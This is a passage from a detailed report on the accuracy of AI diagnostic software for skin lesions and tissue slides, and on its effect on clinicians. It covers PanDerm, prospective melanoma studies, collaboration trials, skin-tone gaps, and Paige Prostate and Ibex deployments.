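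Even one more photograph helps doctors diagnose correctly. HealthDay's *Dermatoscopy, Close-Up Imaging Provide Complementary Diagnostic Insight* (2026) describes a study by Müller and colleagues at the Medical University of Vienna, in which 283 readers diagnosed skin cancers and look-alikes from 1,567 pairs of images, each with a dermoscopic image and an ordinary close-up. Adding the dermoscopic image multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.52, and adding the close-up multiplied them by 1.40.

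Software can also have some of the doctor's advantages. Dermatologists look for the "ugly duckling", a mole that differs from the patient's others. Yan and colleagues built this comparison into a screening program, which measures how much each lesion differs from the average of all the lesions on the same person. Using this comparison and two other checks, the program found malignant lesions in 79 of 80 patients. It flagged 3,498 lesions for closer examination, while the staff who had reviewed the photographs flagged 8,913.

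Follow-up is harder to reproduce. To compare photographs of the same mole taken at different times, Yan and colleagues first had to remove hairs and dark corners, align the images and outline the lesion, adjustments that a dermatologist makes without thinking. On one dataset, this preparation raised PanDerm's score for detecting change from 0.596 to 0.706.

Labels also differ in quality. Paige Prostate's came from pathologists who had diagnosed the tissue, whereas the São Paulo labels came from dermatologists who had not examined the patients in person. If one in ten of the São Paulo labels were wrong, the network would have learned from nearly 6,000 errors. Doctors can also learn from wrong diagnoses, because they seldom biopsy the lesions they judge harmless. A dermatologist who has cleared thousands of moles may never have found out that a few were melanomas.

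### Models ranked against years of experience

Counting cases cannot show who diagnoses better. Luc Thomas, a professor of dermatology in Lyon, wanted a direct test, partly because his students kept asking whether they still had to learn the complicated dermoscopic signs of melanoma. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, he says that most earlier contests did not resemble a real consultation, which made them seem unfair to doctors.

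In *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, Anriot, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 652 physicians and three AI models a dermoscopy test that was already used for teaching. The test had 1,117 cases, and each physician diagnosed a random sample of 100, stratified to keep the mix of cases balanced. Some physicians took the test more than once, for a total of 1,092 attempts. The cases included rare tumours such as Merkel cell carcinoma, and the photographs varied in quality, as they do in a clinic. Each case came with at least one ordinary photograph, a dermoscopic image and details about the patient.

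The models were an older convolutional neural network and two versions of PanDerm. One version received only dermoscopic images, while the other also received the clinical photographs and patient data. Some of the paper's authors were on the team that built PanDerm. The main measure was how often a reader or model chose the correct diagnostic category out of nine.

| Reader or model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
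|---|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years' experience | 74.2% | 5.7 |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic images only | 72.2% | 3.5 |
| Physicians with less than 3 years' experience | 68.2% | 7.6 |
| PanDerm with clinical photographs and patient data | 66.3% | 3.8 |
| All physicians | 65.9% | 10.5 |
| Older neural network | 56.7% | 3.9 |

The image-only PanDerm scored 4.0 percentage points higher than physicians with less than three years' experience (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 4.9). It matched those with three to ten years' experience and scored two points lower than the most experienced group. By the caseload estimates above, three to ten years of practice amounts to between 5,500 referrals and 66,000 visits. Doctors therefore reached PanDerm's level with roughly 30 to 400 times fewer cases than PanDerm had images. The comparison is rough because the study measured experience in years of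 using dermoscopy, and some readers probably used it only part-time.

The published average for physicians with less than three years' experience, 68.2%, is higher than the average for all physicians, even though accuracy rose with experience. The 68.2% figure probably excludes physicians with less than one year's experience, for whom The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* gives 59.1%. The abstract also gives the physicians' 9.2-point lead over the older network a confidence interval of −9.8 to 8.5, which includes zero and so contradicts the reported P value of less than 0.001. The interval was probably meant to be 8.5 to 9.8.

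On a test of 100 random cases, luck alone would give the scores of a reader with a true accuracy of 72% a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. PanDerm's scores varied less than that, as expected of a program that took a stratified test many times. The physicians' scores had a standard deviation of 10.5 points, so much of their spread reflects real differences between readers. Even among the most experienced physicians, about a third of the tests would have come out below PanDerm's average if the scores followed a bell curve, so a patient who sees an unknown dermatologist can't count on 74.2% accuracy.

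PanDerm did better at the simpler task of separating benign from malignant lesions. The image-only version had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians, according to The ASCO Post. PanDerm's area under the curve was 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the physicians' consensus. It correctly identified 94% of benign lesions, while the physicians identified 65%.

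These figures also imply that PanDerm missed about three in ten malignant lesions at this threshold, since a balanced accuracy of 0.82 with a specificity of 94% means a sensitivity of about 70%. A lower threshold would catch more of them but reduce specificity. The most experienced physicians had the best sensitivity, according to a passage from the paper quoted in McNulty's *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (2026). Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that physicians in general were more sensitive than the models, but this does not fit the other numbers, which imply a sensitivity of only 65% for physicians overall.

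The extra information about each patient lowered PanDerm's accuracy in choosing among the nine categories from 72.2% to 66.3%. Anriot and colleagues think the clinical photographs caused the drop. PanDerm had trained on close-ups, while the test photographs were often taken from farther away and showed more of the surroundings. Müller and colleagues found the opposite effect in human readers, who improved when they received a second kind of picture.

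The study's readers were mostly French, and its patients were mostly of European origin, few of them with darker skin. Because the test used only images, the experts could not touch the lesion, ask a follow-up question or examine the patient's other moles, so their results may understate how well they do in a clinic.

Other evidence on experience is mixed. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* includes a study by Tschandl and colleagues with 95 readers, in which the area under the curve was 0.655 for readers with less than three years' experience and 0.741 for those with more than ten. The Hospitalist describes a study of 14 dermatologists that found no correlation between years in practice and performance. They had practised for 16 years on average, so most were probably past the years when skill improves fastest. Only six had formal training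 in dermoscopy, and years of practice without training may improve performance little.

### Whether more images would close the gap

PanDerm was only two points behind the experts. Thomas thinks a larger training set could let it overtake them, but he doubts this will happen. Collecting many more images with known diagnoses would be expensive, he argues, and the classification of skin diseases keeps changing. When specialists redefine a disease, someone has to relabel the old images, while a dermatologist can read the new definition and apply it. The cost of collecting diagnosed images matters more for adapting and testing the model than for pretraining, which needs no diagnoses.

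Yan and colleagues found that PanDerm's average performance on eight tests improved as they increased its training set from 0.8 million to 1.8 million images. However, with a third less training data, PanDerm also outperformed SwAVDerm, an earlier skin model trained on images from search engines. The training method can therefore make up for a smaller collection.

Useful training images need not be medical. To choose the second network, which supplied PanDerm's targets during pretraining, Yan and colleagues tried a general network trained on everyday images with text, and versions specialised in biomedicine and dermatology. The general network gave the best results, probably because the specialised ones had learned from far fewer images.

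Comparisons between separate studies also give little support to a simple rule that more training images are better. Tschandl and colleagues trained their network on 13,724 images, about a tenth as many as Stanford used, and it still reached 80.5% sensitivity and 53.5% specificity, slightly above the clinicians' 77.6% and 51.3%. The review classes both networks as comparable to clinicians. But the two studies used different test images and readers, so their results do not prove that the smaller collection was just as good.

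Variety may explain part of the pattern. PanDerm beat the next-best models by an average of 8.0% on clinical photographs and 5.1% on dermoscopic images, but by only 0.9% on tissue images. Tissue tiles made up about a quarter of its training set, but most of them came from those 475 slides. Hundreds of tiles from one slide share the same patient, stain and scanner, so the network learns less from each additional tile. The tissue tests may also have left less room for improvement. The review *Pathology Foundation Models* likewise found that variety often matters more than quantity for slide models in general. A smaller collection drawn from many hospitals and diseases may therefore be as useful as a much larger one from a single centre.

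The FDA applies the same reasoning to programs like Paige Prostate. It requires training cases from several sites, with a range of patients and tissue preparation methods and some difficult diagnoses, but Innolitics' copy of the rules sets no minimum number of training slides. Paige Prostate's training slides all came from one American site and were scanned on one model of scanner, although its developers also tested it on slides that other laboratories had prepared.

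A large collection should help most with rare diseases. If a tumour appears once in every 50,000 consultations, the dermatologist in the NHS estimate would see it about once in her career, and the one with the busy clinic would see it about four times. A collection from 150 clinics could hold dozens of examples. But even a large dataset can contain few examples of a rare disease. Stanford's averaged only 64 photographs per disease, and the common diseases presumably had far more, which would leave fewer for the rare ones.

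Anriot and colleagues noticed that many of the cancers both versions of PanDerm missed were on acral skin (the palms, the soles and the area around the nails). They suspect that public training sets contain too few acral melanomas. A few thousand well-labelled photographs of hands and feet might correct that, but another million cropped images of moles from backs and legs would do little.

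## Skin lesions: accuracy of the software and its effect on clinicians

The physicians who competed with PanDerm worked from stored photographs. Prospective studies come closer to ordinary practice, because investigators enrol patients as they arrive at the clinic and record the dermatologist's and the software's assessments then. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues searched for all such studies that used dermoscopy and had at least 20 confirmed melanomas (*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, 2026). They found 11, with more than 2,500 patients and 50 dermatologists.

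### The software on its own

| | Sensitivity for melanoma (95% confidence interval) | Specificity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 78.6% (67.5 to 88.1) | 75.2% (63.3 to 84.3) |
| Software alone | 80.9% (63.6 to 94.5) | 75.6% (64.5 to 85.6) |

On average, the software and the dermatologists were about equally good at recognising melanoma, but the software's results varied so much that its average is little help to a hospital choosing a product. Its sensitivity ranged from 16.4% to 100%, and the dermatologists' from 41.8% to 96.6%. The software's average of 80.9% is an unweighted mean of ten results from five studies, so a result based on 18 melanomas counts as much as one based on 140. Four of the ten results came from DERM, the system in use in the English NHS, and they average 98%. The other six average 69.5%.

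The lowest results come from Menzies and colleagues, who counted a melanoma as found only if it was the first choice among seven diagnoses. By that rule, one program found 16.4% of the melanomas, another found 50.9%, and expert dermatologists found 61.8%. A dermatologist who ranks melanoma second will often remove the lesion anyway, so these figures probably exaggerate how many melanomas would not have been removed.

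Three of the studies, by MacLellan, Menzies, Winkler and their respective colleagues, tested software and dermatologists on the same lesions.

| Study | Melanomas | Dermatologists: sensitivity / specificity | Software: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacLellan (2021) | 59 | 96.6% / 29.3% | 88.1% / 78.8% and 83.1% / 75.3% |
| Menzies (2023), experts | 55 | 61.8% / 85.5% | 50.9% / 94.0% and 16.4% / 98.3% |
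| Winkler (2023) | 38 | 84.2% / 72.1% | 81.6% / 88.9% |

Each time, the software missed more melanomas and raised fewer false alarms. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues suggest that dermatologists are cautious when they are unsure, and that software could spare patients unnecessary biopsies.

MacLellan's team counted every lesion that the dermatologists wanted to remove as a diagnosis of melanoma, including 106 of the 150 harmless ones. The better of the two programs flagged only 32 harmless lesions, but it missed seven melanomas while the dermatologists missed two. Following the program would therefore have avoided 74 needless excisions and left five more melanomas in place. The dermatologists were right to be cautious if a missed melanoma is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the ratio behind the 5% threshold discussed earlier, but following the program would have been better if it is only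 nine times as bad.

All the programs in the review were convolutional neural networks, the older design that PanDerm beat by more than 15 percentage points in Anriot and colleagues' test. The software results date from 2021 to 2023. Newer models may well do better, but the review contains no prospective results for them.

### Lesions that had already raised suspicion

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues rated most of the studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of how the investigators chose lesions. In nine of the 11 studies, including PROVE-AI, the investigators enrolled only lesions that were pigmented, came from pigment cells or already looked like a possible melanoma. This excluded melanomas that look harmless and many ordinary marks that anyone would judge harmless, so the measured sensitivity is probably too high and the specificity too low.

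Preselection also makes melanoma look more common than it is. About 17% of the lesions in Winkler's study were melanomas. At that rate, with the software's pooled accuracy, about 40% of flagged lesions would be melanomas. If 1% of lesions were melanomas and the accuracy stayed the same, only about 3% of flagged lesions would be melanomas.

Most of the studies also tested only whether the software could distinguish melanoma from other lesions, so clearing a squamous cell carcinoma counted as a correct answer. In nine studies, it is unclear whether the pathologists who made the reference diagnosis knew what the dermatologists had suspected.

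A recent test in Indiana is an extreme case of preselection. *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) evaluated DermFlow, a dermatology program built on the general-purpose model Claude, using 68 pigmented lesions that clinicians had biopsied, 49 of which were melanomas. DermFlow had a sensitivity of 93.9%, compared with 67.3% for the clinicians. But the clinicians' figure is based on the diagnoses they wrote down before the biopsies. They sent all 68 lesions for biopsy, including the melanomas they had not diagnosed. In 39 cases, a mark such as surgical ink singled out the lesion in the photograph, the kind of clue that software can use as a shortcut.

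### Which kind of advice helps

When software assists a doctor, the patient depends on the doctor's accuracy after seeing the software's score. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner et al., 2020) measured this accuracy in 302 readers from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Readers worked online through batches of 28 dermoscopic images, four for each of seven diagnoses. They diagnosed each image first on their own and then again with one of four kinds of help.

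| Kind of help | What the reader saw | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | The network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| Malignancy score | One probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement |
| Similar images | Images with known diagnoses that resembled the lesion | No improvement |
| Crowd opinion | How often 511 earlier readers had chosen each diagnosis | Improved |

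The malignancy score may have failed because the task was to choose a specific diagnosis. A reader who learns that a lesion is 84% likely to be malignant still doesn't know which malignant diagnosis to choose, though she may know enough to order a biopsy. Readers spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds on the full probabilities, and increasingly ignored the images.

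The improvement to 77.0% is large, but a reader who copied the network's first choice would have done about as well, since the network alone averaged 77.7% across the seven diagnoses. *Man, Machine, or Both?* (2026), a commentary on dermoscopy, cites the experiment as proof that doctor and machine did better together than either did alone. The evidence for that is stronger for groups than for single readers. On the same images, the pooled answers of several readers were 73.7% accurate, the network was 76.9% accurate, and the two combined were 81.0% accurate.

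Other studies found similar gains. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* (2020), 12 dermatologists separated melanomas from moles, and the software's advice raised their sensitivity from 59.4% to 74.6% while their specificity barely changed. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024) pooled 12 studies with more than 67,000 assessments. Stanford Medicine, whose researchers led that review, reports that clinicians' sensitivity rose from about 75% to 81.1% with software and their specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. Medical students, nurse practitioners and primary care doctors improved most, by about 13 percentage points in sensitivity and 11 in specificity.

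### Assisted doctors in the clinic

Only one study in Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues' review reported the sensitivity and specificity of dermatologists who used software with their patients. Winkler and colleagues had 22 dermatologists assess 228 lesions on 188 patients, both with and without Moleanalyzer pro, which NICE describes as a source of additional information.

| | Melanomas found (of 38) | Other lesions cleared (of 190) |
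|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists alone | 32 | 137 |
| Software alone | 31 | 169 |
| Dermatologists with software | 38 | 159 |

The review's abstract reports a sensitivity of 91.9% and a specificity of 83.7% for the assisted dermatologists. The 91.9% is probably an error. According to the review's own case counts, the dermatologists found all 38 melanomas, a sensitivity of 100%, and 91.9% is the average of 100% and 83.7%. With only 38 melanomas, the true sensitivity could still be about 91%.

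The assisted dermatologists found six melanomas they had missed alone, and also found the seven the software had missed. They raised 22 fewer false alarms than they had alone, but ten more than the software. This is much better evidence for pairing dermatologists with software than the online experiment, although it comes from one study of preselected lesions.

Two Korean studies tested less experienced doctors. In *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2022) enrolled 285 cases at two hospitals. Trainees examined the patient, took photographs and gave a diagnosis. They then consulted a program called Model Dermatology in 144 cases and only looked at the photographs again in the other 141. The doctoral thesis *Augmented Intelligence in Diagnosing Skin Lesions Suspected of Skin Neoplasms and Onychomycosis* (Kim, 2022) reports that accuracy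 rose from 46.5% to 58.3% with the program and from 46.1% to 51.8% with the second look alone. The difference between the two final figures was not statistically significant.

The second look accounts for a gain of 5.7 points, about half the gain with the software. Tschandl and Rinner's readers also diagnosed each lesion twice, so some of their improvement may have come from looking again. Looking again can't explain all of it, because the readers also got a second look with the malignancy score and with the similar images, and neither helped.

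Han and colleagues followed with what *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* calls the first prospective randomised trial in the field. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms* (2022) reports on 576 cases of suspicious lesions at a hospital in Seoul. The trial randomly assigned patients to assessment with or without the software. Four interns and four first-year dermatology residents made the diagnoses without dermoscopy, and were right in 53.9% of cases with the software and 43.8% without it.

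Almost all of the difference came from the interns, who were right in 54.7% of cases with the software and 30.7% without it. Kim's thesis, which reports slightly different percentages for the same trial, gives separate figures for the residents. The residents scored 51.7% with the software and 56.6% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The attending dermatologists, who didn't use the software, scored 59.3% in the group whose trainees had it.

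The trial was too small to determine whether interns caught more cancers with the software. Their top three diagnoses included a malignant one for 80.0% of cancers with the software (about 16 of 20) and 56.3% without it (about 9 of 16), but the difference was not significant (P = 0.24). In the earlier Korean study, trainees named more diagnoses correctly with the software, but their sensitivity for cancer, based on their first choice, fell slightly from 78.3% to 73.9%.

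### Why beginners usually gain most

Advice improves a doctor's accuracy when it corrects more answers than it spoils:

net gain = share of answers changed from wrong to right − share changed from right to wrong

In the study by Kim and colleagues, trainees changed their first diagnosis in 41 of 144 cases after seeing the software's suggestions. The new diagnosis was right in 29 cases and wrong in 12. Overall, the number of correct diagnoses rose by 17, or 11.8 percentage points, so all 12 wrong changes had replaced a correct diagnosis.

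Beginners have more wrong answers to correct. The interns in the Seoul trial were right in only 30.0% of cases before they saw the software's advice. The software was right in 49.2%, so its answer was often better than theirs. The residents were right in 50.3%, about as often as the software. To gain from its advice, they had to recognise which suggestions were good, and as a group they barely did.

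In Tschandl and Rinner's experiment, the least experienced readers were also more willing to change their diagnoses, revising 26.0% of them, compared with 14.7% for experts. Experts gained 13.4 points when they were unsure of their first answer and nothing when they were confident, because their confident answers were usually right. Tschandl and Rinner suggest that experts who feel sure should ignore the software or not consult it.

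Experience is still a poor predictor of how much an individual doctor will gain. Its correlation with gain in that experiment was −0.18, so it explained about 3% of the variation in gain between readers. In the Seoul trial, one intern improved by 41.4 points and one resident got 5.3 points worse.

AI also helps people with no medical training identify skin conditions. In a randomised study described by Lutton (2026), members of the public identified conditions from photographs correctly 22.8% of the time with an AI tool and 7.9% of the time with their usual methods, such as a web search. When panels of dermatologists supplied the answers through a similar interface, accuracy was 36.2%. However, the AI tool did not improve participants' understanding of what to do next.

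Beginners can sometimes learn from the software and then work without it. Tschandl and Rinner's team noticed that their network gave unusual weight to the surrounding skin when it diagnosed actinic keratosis, a precancerous growth that appears on sun-damaged skin. The team told medical students to look for sun damage around the lesion, and the students then correctly identified 47.3% of these growths, up from 32.5%.

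### Why the gain may shrink with real patients

The choice of images in a study determines how often each disease appears. Tschandl and Rinner showed readers equal numbers of images for all seven diagnoses, and readers gained 31.5 points on actinic keratoses and related early cancers, much more than on the others. Because the numbers were equal, that category accounts for about a third of the average gain. A clinic that mostly sees moles would gain less from the same software and doctors.

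Accuracy also falls on photographs that people take of their own skin. The team's network named the right diagnosis in 53.9% of images taken by 93 Australians, compared with 76.2% on the standard test set. It still identified 95.2% of the patients with skin cancer, partly because most had sent several pictures, but none of the cancers was a melanoma.

Patients also have diseases that the developers left out of the training data. The Seoul trial included 83 conditions, and the program had not been trained on 30 of them. Kim discusses a Chilean study of 340 telemedicine cases, in which an earlier version of the program was right 41.2% of the time, compared with 49.3% for general practitioners. About one in ten of those cases involved a disease that was not in the program's training data.

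Doctors usually diagnose skin lesions more accurately when they examine the patient than when they work from a photograph. Kim cites a comparison on 43 skin tumours in which the software was right 49.5% of the time, dermatologists working from images 37.7%, and doctors who had examined the patients 68.1%. Advice from the software that would have helped the dermatologists working from images might have been of little use to the doctors who had examined the patients.

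Software can help doctors more in a clinic than in an online test. The interns in Seoul improved by more than 20 points with real patients, a larger gain than the average reader made in Tschandl and Rinner's online test. The interns needed practice, though. The software did not improve the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis in the first ten cases, but it added up to 22 points in some later groups of cases. A short experiment may therefore underestimate how much doctors could gain once they are used to a program.

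### General practice

Primary care seems an obvious place to use this software, since GPs see many suspicious lesions but few melanomas. Papachristou and colleagues tested a smartphone app at 36 Swedish primary care centres, where doctors photographed 253 lesions that worried them. Every patient had the usual excision or referral regardless of the app's result, so the study measured the app's accuracy and not its effect on doctors' decisions.

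At its best threshold, the app found 20 of the 21 melanomas (a sensitivity of 95.2%) and had a specificity of 84.5%. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2026) cites the app's 100% sensitivity for invasive melanoma, but this is based on only 11 cancers and is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 72%. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI-based app can help physicians find skin melanoma*, Papachristou, who co-founded the company that developed the app, says it missed no melanomas, which does not fit the 95.2% sensitivity.

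AJMC's *AI-Based Smartphone App Proves Reliable in Diagnosis of Melanoma* quotes the investigators warning against using such an app on every mark a patient has, because they expect an unmanageable number of false alarms. If the specificity stayed at 84.5%, a patient with 50 harmless moles would get about eight false alarms. The investigators think the app could instead help with less suspicious lesions that a doctor would otherwise monitor.

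A randomised trial of Dermalyser, a program developed for primary care, should provide better evidence. It assigns whole health centres to work with or without the software, so that doctors don't switch between the two from patient to patient. FindATrial's *AI decision support for detecting skin cancer in primary care* lists a planned enrolment of 3,000 people at about 30 centres. DecenTrialz lists the trial as still recruiting, with centres in Sweden, Germany, Scotland and the Netherlands. If about 8% of lesions were melanomas, as in the Swedish app study, the trial would include roughly 250 melanomas.

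### Darker skin

Most of these results provide little evidence about patients with dark skin. Dermatologists often classify skin by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (pale skin that always burns) to type VI (the darkest). In Tschandl and Rinner's image set, the Austrian patients had types I to III and the Australians types I or II. The set also included images from Turkey, Argentina and other countries to add variety. Patients in the Seoul trial had types III or IV.

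*Man, Machine, or Both?* notes that public image collections contain far too many pictures of light skin and that diagnostic accuracy is lower for darker skin. In 2022, Daneshjou and colleagues assembled Diverse Dermatology Images, one of the collections built to measure this gap. They found that existing programs and dermatologists both did worse on images of dark skin, and that further training on the new images could close the gap for the programs. Doctors are therefore least able to correct the software when it assesses patients with dark skin, for whom both are less accurate.

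In 2024 Groh and colleagues tested specialists and generalists on photographs of skin diseases in light and dark skin. Software advice made both groups of doctors more accurate, but it widened the gap in generalists' accuracy between light and dark skin. Since generalists gain most from software on average, a health service could become more accurate overall while the accuracy of diagnoses for patients with dark skin fell further behind.

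In people with dark skin, melanoma occurs disproportionately on the palms, the soles and around the nails, where PanDerm missed many cancers. A collection could therefore contain many images of dark skin but few of melanomas at these sites.

Later evidence is limited. *Man, Machine, or Both?* reports that when the FDA authorised the first AI-based skin cancer detection device for primary care in 2024, the agency noted that few data existed on sensitivity for skin types IV to VI and advised caution. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* summarises a study of the consumer app Aysa in semi-urban India. The correct category was among the app's first three suggestions in 86.1% of cases, but its first suggestion alone had a sensitivity of only 10% for malignant tumours. Skin colour may have contributed, but the results don't distinguish its effect from that of the app's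 other weaknesses.

### Biopsies, early melanomas and deaths

*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026), a review, points out that early studies comparing neural networks with dermatologists did not establish whether software reduces missed cancers or unnecessary procedures. Clinical studies have mostly estimated these effects without letting the software affect patients' care.

In PROVE-AI, at a threshold set beforehand for 95% sensitivity, the software flagged 92 of 95 melanomas (96.8%) and cleared 190 of the 508 other lesions. If doctors had biopsied only the flagged lesions, they would have done 193 fewer biopsies, about a third of the total, and missed three melanomas. But they might not have trusted the score enough to do this.

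Tschandl and Rinner's team asked 11 doctors to reconsider lesions from their own clinics, without telling them that they had treated the patients before. After seeing the network's probabilities, the doctors switched from removal to monitoring in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, with no matching increase in wrong switches for malignant ones. But a laboratory had already examined all these lesions, so the doctors took no risk by choosing to monitor one. Doctors would probably have removed some of the monitored lesions at a later visit anyway.

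To show that software finds melanomas earlier, investigators would need to compare the thickness or stage of tumours in patients diagnosed with and without it. Ten of the 21 melanomas in the Swedish app study had not yet invaded deeper skin, but GPs had already found them suspicious without the app. More diagnoses among users would not show earlier detection either. The Hospitalist describes a Dutch analysis of insurance claims from 18,960 users of a skin-checking app and 56,880 non-users. The users had more skin cancers and precancers on record, but also more benign tumours and moles, and the researcher Wakkee thinks some of them were simply very worried about their skin.

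Her team then ran a randomised trial called SPOT, with roughly 226,000 insured adults. After 12 months, it had found no benefit for skin cancer detection, although there were few cancers to detect. The app was for patients, so the result doesn't settle how well software works when doctors use it. It does give an idea of how many participants such trials need. Melanoma deaths are much rarer than diagnoses, so a trial designed to detect a difference in deaths would have to be very large and follow its patients for years.

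## Tissue slides: accuracy of the software and its effect on pathologists

A pathologist can check the results of image software more easily than a dermatologist can, because the tissue stays in the laboratory. She can look at the slide again, magnify the cells that the software marked and order another stain if she is unsure. The software's effect on her diagnosis depends partly on when she sees its result.

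### After the first reading: Paige Prostate

In 2021 the FDA authorised Paige Prostate, the first AI program of its kind. The pathologist first reads the whole slide and chooses "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer", meaning she wants more information. She switches on the software only after that. If it classifies the slide as suspicious, it marks the single spot most likely to contain cancer. Unless she has already diagnosed cancer, she examines the slide again, starting at that spot, and may change her diagnosis. The software doesn't measure or grade the tumour, and its label allows pathologists to use it only to supplement their own reading.

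The FDA's decision summary on Innolitics reports that the software alone had a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 94.0% on 311 slides with cancer and 417 without it. It failed on 17 of the cancer slides. It called nine benign, and it flagged the other eight but marked the wrong spot. The FDA counted those eight as misses, which makes sense because a pathologist who enlarged the marked spot would have found no cancer there.

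In the main study, 16 pathologists read 527 slides, 171 of them with cancer. They read each slide without the software and then immediately again with it. An answer of "defer" counted as positive, since it leads to further tests.

| | Without software | With software | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.5% | 96.8% | +7.3 (3.9 to 11.4) |
| Specificity | 88.4% | 89.5% | +1.1 (−0.7 to 3.4) |

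Most of the gain in sensitivity came from deferrals. Working alone, pathologists called an average of 18 of the 171 cancer slides "no cancer". With the software, they changed about 13 of these calls, fewer than three to "cancer" and the rest to "defer". They also wrongly changed slightly less than one slide, on average, to "no cancer". The share of cancer slides they firmly diagnosed rose only from 75.6% to 80.2%. Deferring is often the right response to a tiny suspicious spot, but the patient then depends on an extra stain or a colleague's opinion, and the study included neither.

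The gain was also uneven. Two general pathologists, who had the lowest sensitivity on their own, improved by 24.0 and 19.3 points. The other 14 readers improved by an average of 5.3 points, and the two specialists among them by 2.9. One reader accounted for nearly all of the small rise in specificity. As with the interns and residents in Seoul, the readers who missed the most on their own improved the most.

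Pathologists would probably gain less in practice than in the study. Every assisted reading was also a second look, and in the Korean study of trainee dermatologists a second look alone produced about half the improvement. The investigators had also added difficult cases, so nearly half of the cancer slides contained a tumour of 0.5 mm or less.

The FDA also noted that the study did not test the effect on a patient's final diagnosis, which is usually based on several biopsies. Its reviewers expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower than 7.3%". A man often has 12 to 14 biopsies, and if three contain cancer, a pathologist misses his disease only if she overlooks all three. At the unassisted miss rate of 10.5% per slide, that would happen about once in 860 such patients if the misses were independent. They are not quite independent, because a tumour that is hard to see in one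 biopsy may be hard to see in the next. Still, the software should help most when a man has one small tumour in one biopsy.

For the Brazilian study *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, investigators took the slides of 100 consecutive patients from a hospital archive and had two more pathologists read them. *Cultivating Clinical Clarity through Computer Vision*, a review, reports that Paige Prostate missed no patient with cancer in this study and shortened the time to diagnosis by 65%. Because the slides came from an archive, the 65% is an estimate of the time that might be saved in routine work.

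### After the diagnosis: Ibex at Maccabi

At Maccabi Healthcare Services, a large Israeli health provider, a second pathologist used to review every prostate biopsy that the first had diagnosed as cancer. Nobody rechecked the roughly 60% of prostate biopsies that the first pathologist had diagnosed as benign. In March 2018 Maccabi began running software from the Israeli company Ibex Medical Analytics on all new prostate biopsies. The software raises an alert when its result disagrees with the pathologist's diagnosis, and a pathologist then reviews the slide.

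Before the launch, Ibex and Maccabi ran the software on 80 old cases that pathologists had called benign. It found two missed cancers, both small and low-grade. Two years after those biopsies, doctors had diagnosed both men with higher-grade cancer and removed their prostates. In live use, the software found a low-grade cancer in a 55-year-old man whose biopsy the pathologist had called benign.

The developers chose a threshold that would flag about 10% of benign slides, the same share that the laboratory set for its quality checks. A laboratory that already rereads one in ten benign slides at random can therefore reread the flagged slides instead, with little extra work.

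Maccabi added breast biopsies in December 2019, and their published record is more detailed. Sandbank, Bataillon and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, report on 5,954 cases from March 2020 to June 2021. The software raised an alert when it found signs of invasive or in situ cancer in a case that the pathologist had judged less serious. Invasive cancer has spread into the surrounding breast tissue, while in situ cancer is still confined to the milk ducts.

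| Pathologist's diagnosis | Software's alert | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Invasive cancer | 272 |
| Benign | In situ cancer or a related growth | 237 |
| In situ cancer or a related growth | Invasive cancer | 81 |

If no case had two kinds of alert, pathologists had to reopen 590 cases in 16 months, or eight or nine a week. That was about one case in ten. Three-quarters of the alerts required no change to the diagnosis. These usually had harmless causes, such as dead fat tissue or benign fibrous growths that resemble cancer. The other quarter led pathologists to order more sections or stains.

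Some of those alerts exposed cancers that the first pathologist had missed. Sandbank and colleagues show one biopsy, originally diagnosed as in situ cancer, in which the software marked several areas of invasive cancer.

The software alerts pathologists only to cancers they may have missed. It raises no alert when a pathologist diagnoses cancer in healthy tissue, an error that could lead to unnecessary surgery. Sandbank and colleagues, whose team included Ibex staff, report a sensitivity of 98.1% and a specificity of 96.2% for invasive cancer in routine use. But they measured both against the pathologists' sign-out reports, so a cancer that both the pathologist and the software missed counts as a correct result.

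### During the reading: the CONFIDENT-B trial

Before or during breast cancer surgery, doctors trace the sentinel lymph nodes, the first to drain the tumour, and remove them to find out whether the cancer has spread. A pathologist then searches about nine slides per patient for tumour cells, which may be few, and about two-thirds of patients have none. If she finds none, Dutch guidelines require immunohistochemistry, a stain that makes tumour cells stand out and costs about €25 per slide.

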